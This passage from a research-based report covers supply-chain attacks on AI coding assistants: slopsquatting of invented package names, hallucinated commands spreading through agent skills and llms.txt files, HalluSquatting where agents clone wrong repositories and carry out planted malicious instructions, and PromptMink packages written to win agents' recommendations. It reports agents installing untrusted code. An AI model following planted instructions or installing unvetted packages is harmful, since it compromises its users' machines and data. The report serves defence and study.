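An assistant could leave out material from strangers, or at least show the programmer what it has collected. This would help most against attached web pages and copied rules files, and less against a malicious colleague, whose code the assistant needs in order to be useful. Štorek and colleagues also considered replacing all names with neutral ones before the model reads the code, but models rely on descriptive names and would write worse code without them. A log of which files went into each answer could help an investigator trace a flaw back to the renaming, though it wouldn't prevent an attack.

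Training models to ignore such changes may not be enough. When Štorek and colleagues trained three models on examples of their attack, the attack still succeeded more than 87% of the time. But these were small models that only judged whether code was defective, so the result may not apply to models that write code.

Programmers can also scan the finished code, which works regardless of how the flaw got there. In Jenko and colleagues' study, 98% of a sample of CodeQL's warnings were correct, but the researchers knew which flaw to expect and ran only the relevant rules. A company that scans for everything will get more false alarms. Scanners can also give different results for the same code. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe code that turns a visitor's data into program objects without checking it first, which could let an intruder run commands. CodeQL did not flag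 the code, but the scanner Bandit and GPT-4o both did.

### Models trained to write secure code

Another approach is to make the model prefer secure code. In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) retested three methods. SVEN puts a learned string of numbers before the prompt to steer the model towards secure code. SafeCoder fine-tunes the model on examples of secure code. PromSec repeatedly repairs the model's code and rewrites the prompt until a scanner finds no more flaws.

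The researchers slightly changed the comments in the prompts. When they reworded a comment as a beginner's question, SVEN's share of secure programs fell by 9 percentage points from 93.7%, and SafeCoder's fell from 89.0% to 86.3%. When they reversed the security advice, for example from "validate inputs" to "disable input validation", SVEN's share fell by 13 points and SafeCoder's by 8.

The second change is a harsh test, because a model that follows instructions should perhaps follow the comment. A beginner's question contains no request for insecure code, and the researchers describe SafeCoder's loss in their position paper as "minor sensitivity rather than severe brittleness". PromSec seemed to improve with every change, by up to 10 points, but only Bandit had checked its code.

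The researchers then used a set of tasks with tests of whether the code was secure and whether it worked. The table compares CodeQL's results with the share of programs that passed the tests.

| Method | Secure according to CodeQL | Secure and working | Secure and working, advice reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 5.8% | 1.3% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 13.3% | 3.1% |

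Much of the code that passed CodeQL's checks didn't work. This may explain PromSec's apparent improvement, since 60% of its programs failed to run properly with the original comments and 71% with the reversed advice.

The exact figures are doubtful. A stricter count, which also requires programs to pass checks by CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o, gives higher rates of 7.0% to 15.5%. The two counts can't both be right, because adding requirements can't increase the number of programs that pass. By the stricter count, reversing the advice also slightly raised the rates for SVEN and PromSec.

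The low rates also don't show that the security methods broke the code, because SVEN and SafeCoder run on old, fairly weak models. On a standard coding test, one of SVEN's models solved 14.0% of tasks on the first attempt without the method and 11.7% with it. The same methods might leave far more code working on a current model.

Jenko and colleagues searched for the most damaging wording, while Tessa and colleagues had GPT-4o write their changes without such a search. An attacker who ran one against SafeCoder would probably find wording that does more harm than a beginner's question.

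## Malicious packages that coding assistants recommend

A program with no insecure code of its own can still infect a computer if it installs a malicious package. Python programmers mostly download packages from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers from one called npm. A command such as `pip install numpy` specifies only a package name, and the registry sends whatever the owner of that name has published. Anyone with an email address can publish a package under an unused name, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads.

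### Names that a model makes up

When a language model doesn't produce the right package name, it often produces one that follows the usual naming conventions. For example, JavaScript programmers can update old code with two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. A model apparently merged their names into "react-codeshift", which sounds plausible but didn't exist until a security researcher registered it in January 2026.

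If a coding assistant recommends a made-up package name that nobody has registered, the installation fails. In an attack called slopsquatting, an attacker has already found such a name in a model's output and published malware under it.

The attack depends on models repeating their mistakes. Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Evolution* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers ran the same prompts ten times. Of the invented package names, 43% appeared in all ten runs and 58% appeared more than once.

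In an older attack, typosquatting, the attacker registers a name one or two letters away from that of a popular package and waits for somebody to mistype it. Programmers can avoid this by copying the name instead of typing it, but copying doesn't help if a model gave them the wrong name. Coding agents are also exposed to typosquatting. *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* (2026) points out that they install packages without a person checking the name.

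*Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, on Simon Willison's Weblog, describes an early test in which Bar Lanyado put 2,500 programming questions to several models and published a harmless package under a name they kept inventing. The package received 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated systems may download the same package repeatedly, so the number of programmers affected was probably much smaller.

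### How often models invent packages

At the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Spracklen and colleagues presented the first large measurement of how often models mention packages that don't exist. They collected 576,000 pieces of code from 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

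*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and collected 199,840 answers.

| Model | Invented, share of package mentions | Answers with an invented package | Answers without usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% | 8.1% |
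| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% | 31.5% |

These figures come from the paper's fourth version, published in November 2026. Earlier versions gave rates of 4.6–6.1%, which were too high for two main reasons. Churilov had compared the names with lists from 2025, so some packages published since then were counted as invented. Churilov had also counted some correct lines of code as errors, because a Python package can be installed under one name and imported under another. For the new version, Churilov checked every name against the live registries.

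The five models were no better than the best model of 2024, but DeepSeek V3.2, the only open one, now matched the commercial models. Ordinary questions seem to cause fewer errors than the table suggests. On questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, the models invented 2.3–3.1% of packages, compared with 4.8–5.4% on questions that a language model had written. The models also could not look anything up, whereas many coding assistants now can.

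Altogether, the models invented 2,282 different names, and all five invented the same 104 (earlier versions said 127). These shared names are less than 5% of the total, but they account for a large share of the mistakes:

$$\frac{2{,}699\text{ mentions of shared names}}{6{,}363\text{ mentions of invented names}}\approx42\%$$

An attacker could therefore reach users of several companies' models by registering a few names. Even so, each shared name appeared only about 26 times on average, or roughly once in 7,700 answers. Slopsquatting is a poor way to target a specific person, but it could catch many people if an assistant answers millions of questions a day.

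Attackers can't register all 104 names. Four belong to a section of npm that only one organisation can publish in, and PyPI blocks some others. When PyPI's security team and the security company Socket reviewed the earlier, longer list, they found 53 names that an outsider could have registered. The attack also overlaps with typosquatting, because 54 of the 104 names differ from a real package's name by one character.

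### Do attackers register the invented names?

Churilov could test this because of a mistake. On 29 April 2026, Churilov sent the list of shared names privately to PyPI and Socket, and the next day accidentally put it in a public folder, where it stayed until November. By then, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (about 1%). One was among the 104 published names, and the other 24 were among the 2,178 unpublished ones.

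Publishing the names had no detectable effect on whether people registered them. The main comparison matched published names with similar unpublished ones. People had registered 0 of the 87 published names and 2 of the 101 unpublished ones, and the 95% confidence interval rules out an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points. But few people may have seen the list, since the archived copy had only 20 downloads and one outsider had copied the folder. The result provides little evidence about what would happen if a list circulated among criminals.

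Churilov also found that at least 23 package names suggested by the models had hosted malware that the registries later removed. After the test, someone published malware under another of the suggested names, and npm removed that package too.

These findings are compatible, because attackers can find names without anyone's list. Churilov's calls to the models cost about $1,160, and a criminal interested in one subject could spend much less. Some names are also easy to think of without a model. The overlap of 23 names therefore doesn't show that criminals got them from models, since the malware may have been meant for people who mistype or guess package names. Models may even have learned some of the names from web pages about the malware. The same problem arose with the invented web domains in Unit 42's study.

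The 1% figure doesn't measure the number of attacks either. Of the 25 newly registered packages, 22 contained files that Churilov didn't inspect, and some may belong to honest developers who liked the name. But an attacker needs to register only a few names that models suggest often.

### When an invented name gets into the instructions

An invented name can do more harm when somebody copies it into instructions that many agents follow. The name "react-codeshift" spread through "skills", which are files that tell an agent how to do a particular task. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen (2026) traced the name to 47 skills that a language model wrote and somebody added to a public GitHub repository in October 2025. People copied the repository, and one of them translated the file containing the name into Japanese. When Eriksen registered the name on 14 January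 2026, 237 repositories contained a command to download and run the package.

Eriksen's package contained no malware. It had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal for a new package because security scanners and copies of the registry download everything. Downloads of an unused package then usually drop to zero, but this one had 12 more over the next five days. Eriksen concludes that agents were following the skills. That is plausible, but download counts don't show who downloaded the package, and a few of the downloads could have come from people or slow scanners.

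A study reported in August 2026 gives stronger evidence that agents install such packages. Many companies now publish a file called llms.txt to help AI agents navigate their websites. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) reports that researchers at an Israeli startup scanned 6,214 websites of defence contractors and other large companies. They found 8,265 llms.txt files and longer versions of them. Of these, 120, each on a different site, pointed to unregistered packages or web domains. Ars Technica's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed unowned code inside corporate networks* (2026) counts 227 such install commands in company documentation.

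The researchers registered a few of the names and published packages that contacted their server when run. Within an hour, a computer at a Fortune 500 company had contacted the server, and a few dozen more responses followed. According to a copy of the Ars Technica report posted on nostr.ae, the packages also recorded which programs had started each installation, including Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research.

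It is unclear how many of these names a model had invented. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* also mentions documentation that was outdated or wrong. In either case, an agent that follows the company's own instructions will install the attacker's package, even if the model never invents a name.

### Agents that guess where a project is

Agents also download whole projects from GitHub, where a project's address consists of an owner and a project name. People often remember only the project name when they ask an agent to "clone" (download a copy of) a project, so the agent has to work out the owner. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on this step called HalluSquatting. The attacker registers the wrong owner name that models tend to guess and puts malicious instructions in a project under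 that name.

The researchers asked six models for the command to clone ten newly popular projects from 2025, 100 times each. The models gave the wrong address in 92.4% of cases, compared with 0.9% for five well-known projects from 2013 to 2018, probably because most of the newer projects appeared after the models' training data ended. Popular new projects are therefore good targets for attackers, because many people ask for them and few models can correctly identify the owner.

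Most wrong answers were of no direct use to an attacker. Some pointed to accounts that already belonged to someone else, and others contained a placeholder such as "username". But 27% of all answers contained an owner name that anyone could have registered. Models often used the project's name as the owner's name, so an attacker could predict some of these errors without querying a model.

The newer Cursor CLI, the command-line version of Cursor, made far fewer errors when it searched the web first. When told to clone one of the new projects, four of the six models searched in 59–99% of runs, and their error rates fell to 1.5–8%. Claude Opus 4.5 made no errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in only 31% of runs and was wrong 71.5% of the time.

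Whether a model searched also depended on how the user worded the request. The table shows the averages for five projects in Cursor CLI.

| Request | Gemini 3 Flash: searched | Gemini 3 Flash: wrong | Claude Sonnet 4.5: searched | Claude Sonnet 4.5: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone the project | 99% | 12% | 21% | 79% |
| "I need to" clone the project | 95% | 13% | 53% | 49% |
| Print a command to clone it | 2% | 98% | 49% | 50% |

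GPT-5.2 followed the same pattern as Gemini. A user who asks for a command will probably paste it into a terminal, so printing one requires similar care to running it. Searching doesn't always prevent mistakes. When told to clone one project whose name was similar to something else, Gemini searched every time but was still wrong in 55% of runs.

The researchers then tested the whole attack on one project, with 20 attempts for each combination of assistant, model and malicious instructions. They registered the wrong owner name and published a harmless copy of the project there. After an assistant downloaded it, they added malicious files to the downloaded copy on their own computer. Depending on the combination, the assistant downloaded the wrong project and carried out the instructions in 20–65% of attempts. In some cases, the user first had to ask a follow-up question, such as how to run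 the project. These rates are probably higher than they would be for a typical project, because five of the six models gave the same wrong address for this one in 76–87% of answers.

HalluSquatting also works on skills. ClawHub, a marketplace for skills used by the assistant OpenClaw, gives each skill a display name and a separate identifier. OpenClaw often shortened a name by dropping a word such as "skill", or made up an identifier from the display name, so even a user who copied the name correctly from the marketplace could get the wrong skill. In 127 of 140 attempts with 14 skills, the assistant chose an identifier that an attacker could have registered. The researchers picked those skills because their names were prone to such mistakes, so the 91% rate doesn't apply to the marketplace as a whole, which has more than 56,000 skills.

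Few of the companies that Spira and colleagues contacted accepted responsibility. GitHub replied that letting people use available names is expected behaviour, and Anthropic and OpenAI considered the reports outside the scope of their reward programmes. Google passed the report to a product team. ClawHub said that its automated reviews block malicious skills. The researchers hadn't tested those reviews because they never uploaded a malicious skill. ClawHub was also considering reserving risky names and making assistants look up a skill before installing it.

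### PromptMink: packages that recommend themselves

An attacker can also publish a package that does something useful and hope that an assistant will choose it. The security company ReversingLabs found such a campaign and named it PromptMink. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) attributes it to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea, because it resembles the group's earlier attacks in its targets, servers and persistence.

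The campaign's bait packages offered tools for cryptocurrency developers and contained no malware themselves. Each one depended on many other packages, most of them popular and harmless but a few malicious. When a programmer installs a package, npm normally installs its dependencies too, so installing the bait also installed the malware. The malware stole files that may contain passwords and keys, and later versions also gave the attackers remote access or copied entire projects.

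This arrangement let the attackers keep the bait packages and their reputation when npm removed the malware. When npm took down one malicious package on 7 October 2025, the attackers published the same code under a new name the same day and updated the bait to use it. Over seven months, ReversingLabs found more than 300 versions of 60 packages.

On 28 February 2026, somebody added one of the bait packages to a cryptocurrency trading bot, in a code change that listed Claude Opus as co-author. A month earlier, an AI agent had written on Moltbook, a website where agents post about their work, that it had used the same package to create a cryptocurrency.

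Pezo suspects that coding agents were the real targets, because the documentation was detailed and full of boasts about how well each package did its job. An attacker can test such text on a model before publishing it, and adjust it until the model recommends the package. These attackers may have done so, but Pezo has no direct evidence of it. Good documentation also attracts human programmers, as the scammers behind the fake Solana API presumably knew. The attackers also used language models to write much of their material, which could explain its style.

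Pezo also writes that the campaign fooled agents more successfully than people, but describes only two cases in which the packages were used. Both were public because agents or their owners had published their work, and human programmers who installed the packages may have left no trace. The record of the change doesn't show whether Claude chose the package or a person asked for it. ReversingLabs sells tools that check packages for coding agents, so it benefits if companies worry about this risk.

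### Checking a package before installing it

The simplest defence is to check whether a package exists in the registry. This catches an invented name only while nobody has registered it, when installation would fail anyway. Once an attacker has registered the name, the package passes the check and the assistant installs it. The check is still useful when an assistant writes code or documentation, because it can stop an invented name like "react-codeshift" from spreading before somebody registers it.

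Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a detector with a second layer for package names that exist. It uses ten features of a package, such as the length of its name and whether its page links to GitHub. They tested it mainly on code from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The detector flagged 179 package mentions, half of which referred to packages that existed on PyPI, so an existence check would have missed them.

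Raj and Sahu judged the flagged packages by their names and registry details, and some may be legitimate but have few maintainers, so the result doesn't mean that half of them were attacks. The test was also small, and about a third of its 300 prompts were designed to make the model invent or recommend doubtful packages. On routine tasks, the model almost always produced code that passed the detector.

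Two features, the number of maintainers and the GitHub link, provided 82% of the information the detector used. A simple rule based on two features did as well as the trained detector. Attackers can fake both features by adding a few accounts and a GitHub page.

Asking a second model to choose a package has limited value. When Llama 3.1 8B kept failing, Raj and Sahu gave the task to a larger Llama model, which also failed in about 84% of cases. A model from another company might do better, but Churilov's 104 shared names show that models from four companies can make the same mistake.

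Waiting to install new packages gives some protection, because security companies often find malware soon after it appears. According to Simon Willison's Weblog, the installation tools pnpm and Yarn added settings in September 2025 that hold back very new releases. Three of the PromptMink packages appeared on 22 and 23 September 2025, and npm removed them on 7 October, so a one-day delay would have been too short to help, but three weeks would have been enough.

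An age limit would probably not have protected the cryptocurrency trader. The malicious package behind the bait had been on npm since 7 October, almost five months before somebody added the bait to the project. Its first version already stole files. An attacker who registers an invented name can also wait until the package is old enough to pass the limit. Checking a name against databases of known malware would help with the 23 names in Churilov's study, but not with a malicious package that nobody has reported.

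daily.dev's *Supply chain attacks take aim at your AI coding agents* lists three stricter measures that security agencies recommend: a trusted registry, an approved list of packages for agents, and human approval before installation. An approved list blocks an invented package name whether or not an attacker has registered it. But somebody has to maintain the list, and the company also has to check each package's dependencies, since a reviewer who looked only at the code of a PromptMink bait package would have found nothing malicious.

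Asking for confirmation before installation helps only if the person learns something from the prompt. npm's tool for running packages already asks before it downloads a new one, and Eriksen observes that both agents and people just accept. The prompt shows the package's name, which an attacker has made look normal. A better prompt would show who published the package, when it first appeared and what else it would install. The assistant could also give the source of the name, such as the project's official documentation or the model's memory.
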